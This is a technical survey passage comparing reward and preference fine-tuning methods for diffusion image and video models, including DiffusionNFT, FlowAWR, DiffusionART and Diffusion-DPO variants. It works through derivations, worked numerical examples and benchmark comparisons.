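An ideal network trained by weighted regression, with the ratings as weights, would learn v_good, which is v_old + Δ/R(x_t). At β = 1, DiffusionNFT's step from v_old is therefore 2R(x_t) times as long as weighted regression's, so the two are equal where good and bad images are equally likely. Because the ideal targets are similar, any advantage DiffusionNFT has at this setting must come mainly from less noisy or more stable training.

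Smaller values of β give larger steps, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible result. In the one-dimensional example with ratings of 1 and 0, the ideal velocity at x_t = 0 and t = 0.5 is −2 at β = 1, which corresponds to a clean value of +1. At β = 0.1 it is −20, which corresponds to a clean value of +10, although the model only generates +1 and −1. Real training avoids this mainly because v_old changes after every round, long before the network reaches the minimum.

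Each round has four steps:

1. Generate 24 images for each of 48 prompts with any sampler and no guidance.
2. Score the images and convert the rewards to ratings.
3. Add noise to the finished images and train v_θ with the two-part loss.
4. Update the sampling model, v_old, as a slowly averaged copy of the trained one, and discard the images.

### Tests of DiffusionNFT

When Zheng and colleagues removed the negative part of the loss while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, rewards collapsed almost at once. They conclude that bad samples are essential in diffusion training, unlike in language model training, where using good outputs alone is a strong baseline.

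The ablation shows that one half of this particular loss doesn't work on its own, which isn't enough to conclude that every method needs low-reward samples. Fan and colleagues used non-negative weights in repeated rounds with the previous version of the same model, and rewards rose while diversity fell.

Giving more weight to low noise levels caused training to collapse, while giving more weight to high noise levels made it more stable. When v_old was set to the newest model after every round, training progressed quickly at first and then collapsed. Training was stable with β near 1, and the reward increased faster with β at 0.1.

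The method raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 in about 1,000 rounds. Its running time was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO's across four single-reward tasks. A single model trained on five rewards for 1,700 rounds scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text accuracy and 23.80 on PickScore, compared with 0.63, 0.59 and 22.34 for the original model with guidance.

### FlowAWR

FlowAWR starts from the reward-tilted distribution and derives how far each image should move the velocity. The earlier analysis of shifted targets gave the ideal correction to the old velocity:

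v* − v_old = E[ ( W / E[ W | x_t ] ) · ( u − v_old ) | x_t ], with W = exp(r/λ) / Z(c)

The difference u − v_old averages zero at every x_t, because v_old is the average of the possible target velocities. Subtracting 1 from the factor in front therefore changes nothing on average, and it turns the factor into a signed advantage:

A(x_0, x_t) = W / E[ W | x_t ] − 1

v* = v_old + E[ A · ( u − v_old ) | x_t ]

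The program can't compute this average over all possible clean images, so it regresses onto the value for one image at a time:

‖ v_θ − ( v_old + A · ( u − v_old ) ) ‖²

Fu and colleagues prove that this has the same gradient as regressing onto v* directly, because the expected squared error toward a noisy target equals the squared error toward the target's mean plus a variance that doesn't depend on the network. The advantage is part of the target rather than a weight on the loss, so the loss still has a minimum when the advantage is negative.

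In practice, FlowAWR replaces E[ W | x_t ] with an average over the G images for the prompt:

A_i = G · exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ) − 1

For two images with rewards 0 and 1 at λ = 1, the normalised weights are 0.54 and 1.46, so the advantages are −0.46 and +0.46. If v_old = 0 and u = 1 for both images, their targets are −0.46 and +0.46.

The method departs from its theory here because the group average estimates Z(c), not E[ W | x_t ]. As explained earlier, this keeps the direction of the correction but changes its length. For rule-based rewards, here GenEval and text accuracy, Fu and colleagues also use a rescaling that can produce advantages below −1. The exact formula never does, so the target on those two tasks is no longer the one they derived.

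### DiffusionNFT as a special case

Dividing DiffusionNFT's loss by β² turns it into two regressions, with targets v_old + (1/β)(u − v_old) and v_old − (1/β)(u − v_old). Fu and colleagues therefore describe DiffusionNFT as a version of their method with fixed coefficients +1/β and −1/β, where the rating only determines each target's weight.

This is correct for each half of the loss, but it makes the methods seem more different than they are. The halves add up to one regression with the coefficient (2r̃ − 1)/β, which does vary with the reward. The table compares the methods on four images for one prompt, with λ, β and S set to 1.

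| Reward | Weight in weighted regression | DiffusionNFT coefficient | FlowAWR advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | −1.00 | −0.87 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.50 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.95 | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 2.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |

DiffusionNFT's coefficients are symmetric and clipped, whereas FlowAWR concentrates its positive updates on the best image. With 24 images, one that gets nearly all the weight has an advantage close to 23, while no image's advantage can fall below −1 without the additional rescaling. FlowAWR therefore makes better use of an outstanding image, but an image that the reward model overrates can also do more harm.

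When differences between rewards are small compared with λ, FlowAWR's advantage is approximately (r − r̄)/λ. DiffusionNFT's coefficient before clipping is (r − r̄)/(βS), so the two methods are nearly the same if λ = βS. With β = 1 and S equal to the standard deviation, βS equals the temperature FlowAWR uses. Setting β to 0.1 corresponds to a temperature one tenth as high.

Fu and colleagues tested fixed coefficients, and the text accuracy and PickScore rewards both deteriorated. But their version trained each image on only one of the two targets, chosen by the sign of its advantage. An image slightly above average therefore gets the full coefficient 1/β, whereas in DiffusionNFT its two targets almost cancel. The experiment is good evidence against using one target per image, but it doesn't show a fault in DiffusionNFT.

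### The consistency force

Training with only one half of DiffusionNFT's loss collapsed in experiments by Zheng and colleagues and by Wan and colleagues. In theory, either half should be enough because both push in the same direction. Wan and colleagues offer an explanation for the collapse.

The theory assumes that v_old is exactly the velocity that an ideal network would learn from the model's own finished images. Call this ideal velocity v_own. A real network doesn't match it perfectly, so there is a gap e = v_own − v_old. At the start of an update, when v_θ = v_old, the average push on the velocity at x_t is then:

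- Δ + R(x_t) · e from the positive half
- Δ − (1 − R(x_t)) · e from the negative half
- 2Δ + (2R(x_t) − 1) · e from both together

In these formulas, Δ is the covariance between the rating and the target velocity at x_t. This matches the earlier definition when the gap is zero. The terms with e have nothing to do with which images are better. Wan and colleagues call them a consistency force, because they pull the network toward imitating its own output or push it away from that output.

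For example, suppose v_old = 0, v_own = 0.1 and every image that could have produced x_t has a rating of 0.8. There is no difference in reward to learn from, so Δ = 0, but the two-part loss still pushes the velocity by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. With ratings of 0.2, it pushes by −0.06.

Without clipping, ratings average one half for each prompt, so the force cancels exactly at t = 1, where x_t contains no information about the image. At lower noise, x_t contains more information about whether the image is good, so R(x_t) moves toward 0 or 1 and the force no longer cancels at each sample.

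The same algebra applies to FlowAWR, although Wan and colleagues don't analyse it. The exact advantage averages zero at every x_t, which would remove the force. The group average is an approximation that makes the advantages average zero only over the whole prompt, so the force returns. The force is stronger in weighted regression because the weights are all positive, so the terms with e can never cancel.

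The algebra is sound, but the evidence that this force causes the collapse is indirect. The team doesn't report the size of the gap or an experiment that removes only this term. It is also unclear why a pull toward v_own should be harmful, since Zheng and colleagues consider consistency with the forward process an advantage of their method. Possibly, the finished images contain errors from sampling in only ten steps, and repeated imitation compounds them.

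The second part of the diagnosis, about the slowly averaged copy, has better evidence. DiffusionNFT's loss contains the term β²‖v_θ − v_old‖², which pulls the network back toward v_old. If v_old is always the newest model, this pull is zero at the start of every round. Wan and colleagues kept the averaged copy for generating images but removed it from the regression target, and training still collapsed. The copy therefore seems to help because of the pull, and generating images with an older model isn't enough.

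### How DiffusionART changes the update

DiffusionART avoids the consistency force by leaving the target velocity u out of the loss. Each round works as follows:

1. Generate K images per prompt with the ODE sampler. Store the noisy samples along each path and the velocities predicted there.
2. Compute the covariance between reward and image, which is the average of (r_i − r̄)(x_{0,i} − x̄_0) over the group. Rescale it so that its root-mean-square value is 1, and call the result G(c).
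3. At every stored sample for the prompt, set the target to v_old − G(c). The sign is negative because the sampler subtracts the velocity.
4. Split the stored samples into two halves and make one update on each.

With two images, G(c) points from the worse image to the better one. The first update pushes every prediction in the direction of G(c). The second also pulls each prediction back in proportion to how far it has moved, and this pull replaces the averaged copy. A mask removes samples whose velocity has moved past a small limit and would move further.

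Using one direction for every noisy sample is a crude approximation. It matches the ideal direction at t = 1, where x_t contains no information about the final image, but it can be quite wrong at low noise. In the one-dimensional example, a sample that will almost certainly become +1 needs no correction, but G(c) still pushes it. The method reduces this problem by weighting the loss by t. When Wan and colleagues made only one update per round, text accuracy rose quickly and then slowly deteriorated, so removing the consistency force wasn't enough by itself to prevent deterioration.

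DiffusionART also gives up one of DiffusionNFT's conveniences, because it has to store samples from the whole path instead of only the finished images.

### Image and video results

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, DiffusionART learned about as fast as DiffusionNFT with settings tuned for each task. It reached Flow-GRPO's 500-step reward in 10.0 times fewer steps on GenEval, 5.2 times fewer on text accuracy and 9.6 times fewer on PickScore.

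The difference was larger on the 12-billion-parameter FLUX.1-dev. After 500 steps, DiffusionART scored 0.968 on GenEval, compared with 0.918 for Flow-DPPO, 0.849 for DiffusionNFT and 0.837 for a faster variant of Flow-GRPO. DiffusionNFT used the settings from the smaller model, so the comparison mainly tests how well settings transfer. Transferring well is still a practical advantage, since tuning on a large model takes a lot of compute.

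For text-to-video training, the team used the 13-billion-parameter HunyuanVideo. VideoReward gave separate scores for prompt match, visual quality and motion quality, which were weighted 7:2:1. The table shows evaluation scores.

| Method | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.20 | 1.94 | 1.12 |
| Flow-GRPO, faster variant | 3.15 | 1.87 | 1.67 |
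| DanceGRPO | 3.92 | 1.21 | 1.69 |
| DiffusionNFT | 6.83 | 2.68 | 2.10 |
| DiffusionART | 8.97 | 4.22 | 2.11 |

DiffusionART and DiffusionNFT scored almost the same on matching the prompt, which had most of the weight. DiffusionART's lead came from the other two scores.

DiffusionART's speed-up over DiffusionNFT depends heavily on the comparison. DiffusionART reached a visual quality of 5.5 in training after 63 GPU-hours, compared with 1,401 for DiffusionNFT, a factor of 22. But the original model already scored 5.2 in evaluation, so reaching 5.5 may be only a small improvement. With equal weights on visual and motion quality and no reward for matching the prompt, DiffusionART took 43 GPU-hours to reach a motion quality of 3, compared with 166 for DiffusionNFT, a factor of 3.9.

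The team also trained Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter model that animates a still image. DiffusionART scored 11.2 for visual quality and 10.5 for motion quality. The best competing scores were 5.8 and 4.7.

VideoReward supplied both the training rewards and these evaluation scores, and the team reports no human ratings. Scores this far above the original model's could reflect much better videos, exploitation of the reward model, or both.

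DiffusionART also works with a judge that only compares videos. The winner of each pair gets a reward of 1 and the loser gets 0, and the rest of the method stays the same. In a test on visual quality alone, training with one pair per prompt reached 12.2 in 261 GPU-hours, while training with scalar rewards for eight videos per prompt reached 13.6 in 891 GPU-hours. Two pairs per prompt reached 10.9, which is lower than the result for one pair, so chance differences between runs may be large.

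### Speed and final scores

Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT and FlowAWR all have results on the same three tasks with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The table gives the score and the number of training iterations for each. All models were trained without guidance. The Flow-GRPO results come from Zheng and colleagues, and the PickScore results use prompts from DrawBench, a separate test set.

| Task | Flow-GRPO | DiffusionNFT | FlowAWR |
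|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.97 in 4,000 | 0.98 in 1,000 | 0.98 in 500 |
| Text accuracy | 0.96 in 1,000 | 0.97 in 150 | 0.975 in 260 |
| PickScore | 23.62 in 4,000 | 24.03 in 2,000 | 24.29 in 1,200 |

The final scores on GenEval and text accuracy are too close to favour any method, so speed matters more. DiffusionNFT needed between a half and about a seventh as many iterations as Flow-GRPO. This is a clear improvement, though smaller than the headline 25-fold speedup, which compares running times.

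FlowAWR's advantage over DiffusionNFT is less certain. Fu and colleagues report that FlowAWR reached DiffusionNFT's best score 4.2 times as fast on PickScore, 3.7 times as fast on HPSv2.1 and 5.2 times as fast on text accuracy. The text comparison used DiffusionNFT's general settings, which gave only 0.89 after 520 iterations. With the settings that its developers recommend for text, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in 400 iterations in the same paper, and Zheng and colleagues reached 0.97 in 150. FlowAWR reached 0.975 with the same averaging schedule for v_old as on the other tasks, although Fu and colleagues rescaled its advantages for text. On PickScore, FlowAWR both learned faster and scored higher than DiffusionNFT.

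An iteration of FlowAWR uses almost the same amount of compute as one of DiffusionNFT. At the reported rate, FlowAWR's PickScore run took about 274 GPU-hours. AWM needed 992 GPU-hours to reach a PickScore of 24.03, but differences in hardware and test prompts could account for part of this gap.

A developer who already uses weighted regression in repeated rounds can switch to FlowAWR or DiffusionNFT fairly easily, since only the loss changes, though the new loss requires one extra pass through a frozen copy of the network. FlowAWR is a reasonable first choice for images because it needed fewer iterations than DiffusionNFT on GenEval and PickScore. For large video models, DiffusionART has the strongest results so far, but they come from a single team.

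None of these methods suits images from another source, such as photographs or the output of a different generator. For these images, the gap e includes the whole difference between the source and the model, so each low-reward photograph would push the model away from photographs in general. Weighted regression is safer for such data because it doesn't use v_old.

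## Choosing between weighted regression and direct preference optimisation

Many developers have a fixed set of human choices between pairs of images and no reward model. Their simplest option is to train on the preferred images with the ordinary denoising loss, which is weighted regression with a weight of 1 for preferred images and 0 for rejected ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses the rejected images. Wallace and colleagues adapted it to diffusion models in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO, which is the starting point for most later work.

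### From the DPO loss to four denoising errors

DPO starts from the formula for the reward-tilted distribution π*, solved for the reward, and puts the network π_θ in place of π*. An image's reward is then λ log( π_θ(x_0 | c) / π_ref(x_0 | c) ) plus λ log Z(c), which is the same for both images in a pair and cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Maximising the probability of people's choices gives the DPO loss:

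−E log σ( λ log( π_θ(x_w | c) / π_ref(x_w | c) ) − λ log( π_θ(x_l | c) / π_ref(x_l | c) ) )

A diffusion model has no ready values for these probabilities, so Diffusion-DPO changes the loss in several steps.

It begins by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished images. Write X_w and X_l for paths that end at the preferred and the rejected image. As Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, explain, this replaces the KL penalty on images with the KL divergence between paths, which is at least as large. The loss becomes

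−E log σ( λ E[ log( π_θ(X_w | c) / π_ref(X_w | c) ) − log( π_θ(X_l | c) / π_ref(X_l | c) ) ] )

The inner average covers the paths by which the current model could have reached the two images. This step does little harm in theory, because if the reward depends only on the finished image, the ideal paths still end in images that follow π*.

Training on whole paths would take too much memory, so the derivation reduces the loss to a single denoising step. The log-probability of a path with N steps is a sum, which equals N times the average over a randomly chosen step. Because −log σ is convex, its value at an average is never larger than the average of its values (Jensen's inequality). Moving the average over t and x_t outside the function therefore gives an upper bound on the loss. The bound is loose when steps differ a lot. If half the steps contribute 2 and half contribute 0, the original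 loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31, while the bound is 0.41.

The bound requires the noisy states that the model would have passed through to generate a given image, which can't be sampled directly. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the forward process to add noise to the finished image. This is exact only if the model's reverse process perfectly undoes the forward process. Otherwise, the result is no longer guaranteed to bound the original loss, and the error can grow as fine-tuning changes the model.

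After that, the algebra is exact again. Given x_t and the clean image, the forward process has a known Gaussian distribution for the next state. Averaging the log-ratio over this distribution leaves differences between squared prediction errors, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. Most implementations replace this factor with a constant. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, treats a ratio of noise variances as approximately 1. Replacing the factor matters more than changing w(t) in weighted regression, because the factor also controls how far the model can move at each noise level before the loss saturates.

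In velocity terms, write e_θ(x_0) = ‖v_θ(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x_0)‖² for the trained network's error on a noised image, and e_ref(x_0) for the reference network's error. The final loss is

L_DPO = −E log σ( −B · [ ( e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w) ) − ( e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l) ) ] )

The scale factor B combines λ, the number of steps and the constant. Each training step draws one t, adds the same noise ε to both images, and computes four errors.

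### The gradient as a signed weight

Suppose that the trained network's error is 0.98 on the preferred image and 1.03 on the rejected one, that the reference network's error is 1.00 on both, and that B = 20. The quantity inside σ, which we can call the margin m, is then

m = −20 · [ (0.98 − 1.00) − (1.03 − 1.00) ] = 1

The loss is −log σ(1) = 0.31. Its gradient is

∇L_DPO = B · σ(−m) · ( ∇e_θ(x_w) − ∇e_θ(x_l) )

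and σ(−1) = 0.27. So this update is the same as an ordinary denoising update with a weight of 20 × 0.27 = 5.4 on the preferred image and −5.4 on the rejected one.

DPO is therefore a form of weighted denoising training in which the signed weights change as the model learns. At the start of training all four errors are 1.00, so m = 0 and the weights are ±10. If the model had learned to favour the rejected image, with an error of 1.03 on the preferred image and 0.98 on the rejected one, the weights would be ±14.6. In weighted regression, an image's weight depends on its reward and stays the same however well the model has learned the image.

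The fading weight makes DPO safer than fixed negative weights, but it doesn't always give the loss a minimum. If many people judge the same pair and 73% choose the first image, the average loss is lowest at a margin of m = 1, where the model also gives the first image a 73% chance of being preferred. Most pairs in public datasets have only one label. For those pairs, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the fading gradient and early stopping limit how far the model changes.

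A larger B makes the gradient fade after a smaller change, so it keeps the model closer to the reference. Practical values are much higher than 20. Li, Xu and colleagues used 2,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6,000 for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in a related loss with the same four errors. At 2,000, a difference of 0.0005 between errors gives a margin of 1.

DPO gives the two images in a pair weights of opposite sign, so the gradients from features they share, such as a generator's typical style, mostly cancel. In theory, with exact probabilities and enough pairs, DPO's target is the reference model tilted towards preferred images, whichever generators made the images. The target of weighted regression is a tilted version of the distribution that the images came from, so it does depend on the generators.

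### The Pick-a-Pic experiments

Wallace and colleagues used Diffusion-DPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2, a larger version of the dataset described earlier. Excluding ties, it has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts. They showed that a diffusion model could learn from a large set of human choices without a separate reward model, and the models they released became a standard baseline.

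Later results are less favourable. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Diffusion-DPO with training on the preferred images alone, using the HPSv2 test prompts. The table gives PickScore on the same scale as the earlier tables.

| Training | SD 1.5, PickScore | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.88 | −0.05 | 22.90 | 0.90 |
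| Preferred images only | 21.68 | 0.66 | 22.28 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 0.17 | 22.88 | 1.02 |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, weighted regression, the simpler method, clearly outperformed Diffusion-DPO. On SDXL, it lowered both ImageReward and PickScore, while Diffusion-DPO raised ImageReward and left PickScore almost unchanged.

The source of the images probably explains the reversal. According to Li, Xu and colleagues, the images in Pick-a-Pic v2 come from a test version of SDXL and from Dreamlike, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Most of them are likely to be better than what the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so imitating even a random selection would help that model. But many of the preferred images are worse than what SDXL produces. The overall quality of the images has little effect on DPO with either model, because DPO learns mainly from the difference between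 the two images in each pair.

### A direct comparison on video

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) contains the most direct test of exponential reward weights against DPO. Liu, Liu and colleagues, who also built the VideoReward scorer, trained an internal text-to-video flow model with one billion parameters. Their dataset has 108,000 videos that 12 other generators made for 16,000 prompts. Annotators compared 182,000 pairs on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.

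For the training experiments, the team replaced the human labels with VideoReward's verdicts, so that one consistent judge supplied both the training signal and the evaluation. The reward was the average of the three scores. The methods were:

- ordinary training on the preferred videos only
- weighted regression with weights exp(r), which means λ = 1
- DPO with the noise-level factor (1 − t)² that follows from the original loss
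- DPO with a constant factor.

All four used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original network frozen. They also used the same learning rate, a batch size of 64 and a single pass through the data.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which VideoReward scored the trained model's video higher than the original model's. Each cell gives the results for visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt, in that order. VBench is a video benchmark with its own score, and TA-Hard is a set of prompts that are hard to match.

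| Method | VBench score | VBench prompts | VideoGen-Eval prompts | TA-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.19 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Preferred videos only | 82.31 | 51 / 65 / 53 | 61 / 76 / 46 | 58 / 76 / 58 |
| Weighted regression | 82.27 | 52 / 64 / 53 | 59 / 70 / 48 | 62 / 79 / 56 |
| DPO, factor (1 − t)² | 80.90 | 88 / 82 / 51 | 88 / 91 / 28 | 84 / 83 / 38 |
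| DPO, constant factor | 83.41 | 93 / 69 / 75 | 91 / 81 / 68 | 77 / 71 / 73 |

DPO with a constant factor beat weighted regression in eight of the nine comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The exception was motion quality on the difficult prompts. When models were trained for prompt match alone, DPO's win rates on the three prompt sets were 69%, 65% and 85%, compared with 60%, 50% and 66% for weighted regression.

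The result is convincing for this kind of data, but it doesn't show that DPO is better in general. None of the videos came from the model being trained, so weighted regression learned to imitate a mixture of 12 other generators. Its results nearly matched those of training on preferred videos, which suggests that imitation mattered more than the weights. The team also tried several scale factors for DPO but reports only one temperature for weighted regression, and it didn't normalise the weights within each prompt. A test on the model's own videos, with tuned and normalised weights, could have produced a different result.

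The improvement is also smaller on the independent benchmark, VBench, than on VideoReward. DPO raised the total VBench score by only 0.22 points. Its quality component fell slightly, from 84.37 to 84.19, even though VideoReward scored the DPO model higher on visual quality 93% of the time on the same prompts. Liu and colleagues had people compare the DPO model with the original, and report that these comparisons confirmed the improvement. They didn't have people compare DPO with weighted regression.

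The (1 − t)² factor that appears when one converts Diffusion-DPO's noise errors to velocity errors can harm training. It led to high scores for appearance but poor match to the prompt. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weaker penalty at high noise, which let the model exploit the reward there. The gradient formula suggests another cause. At t = 0.9 the factor is 0.01, so the initial gradient is a hundredth of its value near t = 0. A diffusion model settles the overall content of a video at high noise, so this version learned a lot about surface detail but little about content. Both effects may have contributed. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the same factor explains why an earlier attempt at DPO for flow models left the model worse than before training.

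Even with the better version, long training made the videos clearly worse, although the scores for individual qualities kept improving. Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA could also make the model collapse.

### D3PO, Diffusion-KTO and PRDP

Three well-known variants each change a different part of Diffusion-DPO. D3PO, which Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, changes the probability used in the loss. It generates both images from the same starting noise, stores the sampling paths, and applies the DPO loss to the exact Gaussian probability of each step, so it doesn't need to replace the reverse process with the forward process. Handling one step at a time also saves memory. The team estimates that training on a whole path at once would take more than 100 GB.

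D3PO assumes that every step in generating the preferred image was better than the corresponding step for the other image. This is often false, as when the preferred image has a good composition but a badly drawn hand, so the method relies on averaging over many pairs. Its step probabilities also have the noisy regression targets that slow down DDPO.

D3PO collects new choices as the model changes. To improve prompt matching, Yang and colleagues generated two images for each of 4,000 prompts in each of 10 rounds, which adds up to 40,000 comparisons. People then judged images for 300 new prompts:

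| Training | Human preference | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 0.04 |
| Preferred images only | 11.0% | 0.08 |
| Weighted regression | 18.7% | 0.17 |
| D3PO | 55.7% | 0.27 |

This is a large win over weighted regression as judged by people, and the video comparison has no such result. Training also used fresh human labels in every round, so the win is evidence for the whole procedure more than for the loss. In the experiments without a reward model, the reference was the model from the previous round, which limits the speed of change but not the total change, as the analysis of repeated rounds showed.

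Diffusion-KTO changes the labels. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted Kahneman–Tversky optimisation so that each image needs only a good or bad label. In terms of denoising errors, it maximises the average of

σ( y · [ −B · ( e_θ(x_0) − e_ref(x_0) ) − Q ] )

where y is +1 for a good image and −1 for a bad one. Q is a baseline, the average log-ratio over unrelated images in the batch, with negative values set to zero. The sigmoid is steepest in the middle, so the gradient fades both for images that the model has learned and for images that it gets badly wrong. This should limit the harm from wrong labels. The team also tried utility functions that are concave everywhere, which resemble DPO, and functions that are convex everywhere. The sigmoid worked best.

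To test the method, they discarded the pairing in Pick-a-Pic v2 and called an image good if anyone had ever preferred it. This gave 237,530 good images and 690,538 bad ones. Human raters preferred the resulting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 to one trained with Diffusion-DPO and to one trained on preferred images. Its ImageReward score was higher than the Diffusion-DPO model's for 78% of prompts and higher than the other model's for 65%. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, Li, Xu and colleagues found a smaller advantage over training on preferred images, with an average ImageReward of 0.53 compared with 0.50 and a slightly lower PickScore of 21.20 compared with 21.24.

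Diffusion-KTO is the closest alternative to weighted regression because both can use the same labels. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (2026) points out that Diffusion-KTO can learn even from a batch that contains only bad images. Weighted regression with weights of 1 and 0 would learn nothing from such a batch.

Proximal reward difference prediction (PRDP) changes the target, and it needs a reward model. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, generate images in pairs and minimise

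( log( π_θ(X_a | c) / π_ref(X_a | c) ) − log( π_θ(X_b | c) / π_ref(X_b | c) ) − ( r_a − r_b ) / λ )²

for two paths X_a and X_b. They prove that the loss is zero exactly when the model has the reward-tilted distribution over paths. DPO learns only which image won, while PRDP also learns by how much, so it knows when to stop. Without clipping, which limits how far each denoising step's log-probability can move from the previous model, training was unstable and the images soon turned into noise.

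The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on a pair at different margins, relative to its push at a margin of 0. For Diffusion-KTO, the margin is the value inside the sigmoid for a single image. For PRDP, the reward difference divided by λ is 1.

| Loss | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.42 | 0.79 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
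| PRDP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Diffusion-DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks incorrectly, which is efficient but risky if the preference labels are unreliable. PRDP corrects the model when it overshoots the target reward difference between two images.

On 45 simple prompts, PRDP reached a PickScore of 27.00, compared with 26.64 for DDPO and 21.79 for the original model. These were the training prompts and the training reward, so the scores show only that PRDP optimises well. More importantly, PRDP trained stably on more than 100,000 prompts, where DDPO failed. PRDP generates and scores new images throughout training, so it is an alternative to the policy gradients of the previous sections more than to DPO on a fixed dataset. Choi and colleagues' regression loss is closely related but uses the ELBO instead of stored paths.

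### When preferred images become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two changes in error. Suppose the trained network's errors in the earlier example were 1.10 and 1.15 instead of 0.98 and 1.03. The margin would still be 1 and the loss still 0.31, but the network would have higher error than the reference on both images.

Fu, Wang and colleagues found that over 2,000 training steps on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the margin improved as intended, but the errors on preferred and rejected images both rose. With longer training, the images became oversaturated and developed texture artefacts.

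Language models have a similar problem, called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes it as a tendency to push the probabilities of both responses toward zero, and looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that prevent it. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several proposed causes, including limited model capacity and pairs of very similar responses. Similarity within a pair is a plausible cause in diffusion models too. Two images of the same scene with the same added noise give the network nearly the same task, so a training step that raises the error on one is likely to raise it on the other.

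A falling probability isn't always harmful. *ACPO* (2026) tested DPO on vision-language models and measured the implicit reward, which is the scaled log-ratio to the reference model. This reward ended at about +2 for preferred responses and −25 for rejected ones. The preferred reward had fallen from an earlier peak, but it was still positive, so these responses were more likely than before training. *ACPO* counters the decline with asymmetric constraints that hold the preferred reward steady, so that most of the change is in the rejected reward. For diffusion models, the visible artefacts are better evidence of harm than the rising error alone.

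Diffusion-SDPO, the method of Fu, Wang and colleagues, deals with the problem by shrinking the gradient from the rejected image. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two errors with respect to the parameters, and let s be the weight on the rejected image. A small step of size η changes the preferred image's error by about

−η · ( ‖g_w‖² − s · g_w · g_l )

If g_w · g_l is zero or negative, any s is safe. If it is positive, the error doesn't rise as long as

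s ≤ ‖g_w‖² / ( g_w · g_l )

Computing both parameter gradients separately made training 72% slower. The team therefore uses the gradients with respect to the network's output, which the loss computes anyway, and multiplies the limit by 1 − μ as a safety margin. This adds less than 1% to the training time, but it makes the guarantee approximate.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard raised Diffusion-DPO's PickScore from 21.31 to 21.74 and its ImageReward from 0.17 to 0.62. But the team set μ to 0.9 for this model, which leaves the rejected image with only about a tenth of its usual influence when the two outputs have similar gradients. The method is then close to training on preferred images alone, which had similar scores of 21.68 and 0.66.

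The results on stronger models, all measured by automatic scores, are better evidence that the safeguard helps. With μ = 0.6 on SDXL, PickScore reached 23.08 and ImageReward 1.03, both higher than with either simpler method. On Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, plain DPO raised an editing benchmark score only from 6.42 to 6.43, while the safeguarded version reached 6.60.

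Weighted regression avoids this failure because it never trains the model to raise its error on any image. A developer who uses DPO should track the preferred images' error relative to the reference on pairs left out of training. Fu, Wang and colleagues suggest increasing μ if this relative error keeps rising, and lowering μ slightly if it is stable but the margin stops improving.

### Is DPO too reluctant to specialise?

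Li, Xu and colleagues criticise Diffusion-DPO for a different reason. They prove that if the method uses many samples from the reference model instead of pairs, its gradient equals the gradient of a forward KL divergence from the ideal path distribution to a rescaled version of the model's path distribution. They argue that forward KL leads to blurry or diluted images because it tends to be mode-covering, which they call "mean-seeking".

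Weighted regression also minimises a forward KL divergence, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer it. The theorem is also compatible with likelihood displacement, in which preferred images become less likely during training. Forward KL should strongly discourage this, but the theorem's practical form normalises probabilities over only the sampled images. If all of them become less likely by the same factor, the divergence doesn't change, so minimising it doesn't prevent preferred images from becoming unlikely.

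Their alternative, divergence minimisation preference optimisation (DMPO), uses reverse KL. With the same margin m as in Diffusion-DPO, the loss for one pair is

σ(m) · log( σ(m) / (1 − α) ) + σ(−m) · log( σ(−m) / α )

where α is the assumed chance that the rejected image is really the better one. The loss has a minimum at m = log((1 − α)/α), which is 4.6 for the team's setting of α = 0.01, so DMPO has a finite target even when each pair has a single label. However, the loss is convex only over a limited range of margins, so the step that uses Jensen's inequality needs an extra assumption.

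At a margin of 2, the gradient of the DMPO loss with respect to the margin is 0.24 times as large as at a margin of 0, the same ratio as for Diffusion-DPO. At a margin of −2, the ratio is 0.60 for DMPO and 1.76 for Diffusion-DPO. The main practical difference is therefore that DMPO gives much less weight to pairs that the model ranks badly wrong. Many of these pairs might be mislabelled or unusually hard, so giving them less weight could help for reasons unrelated to mean-seeking behaviour.

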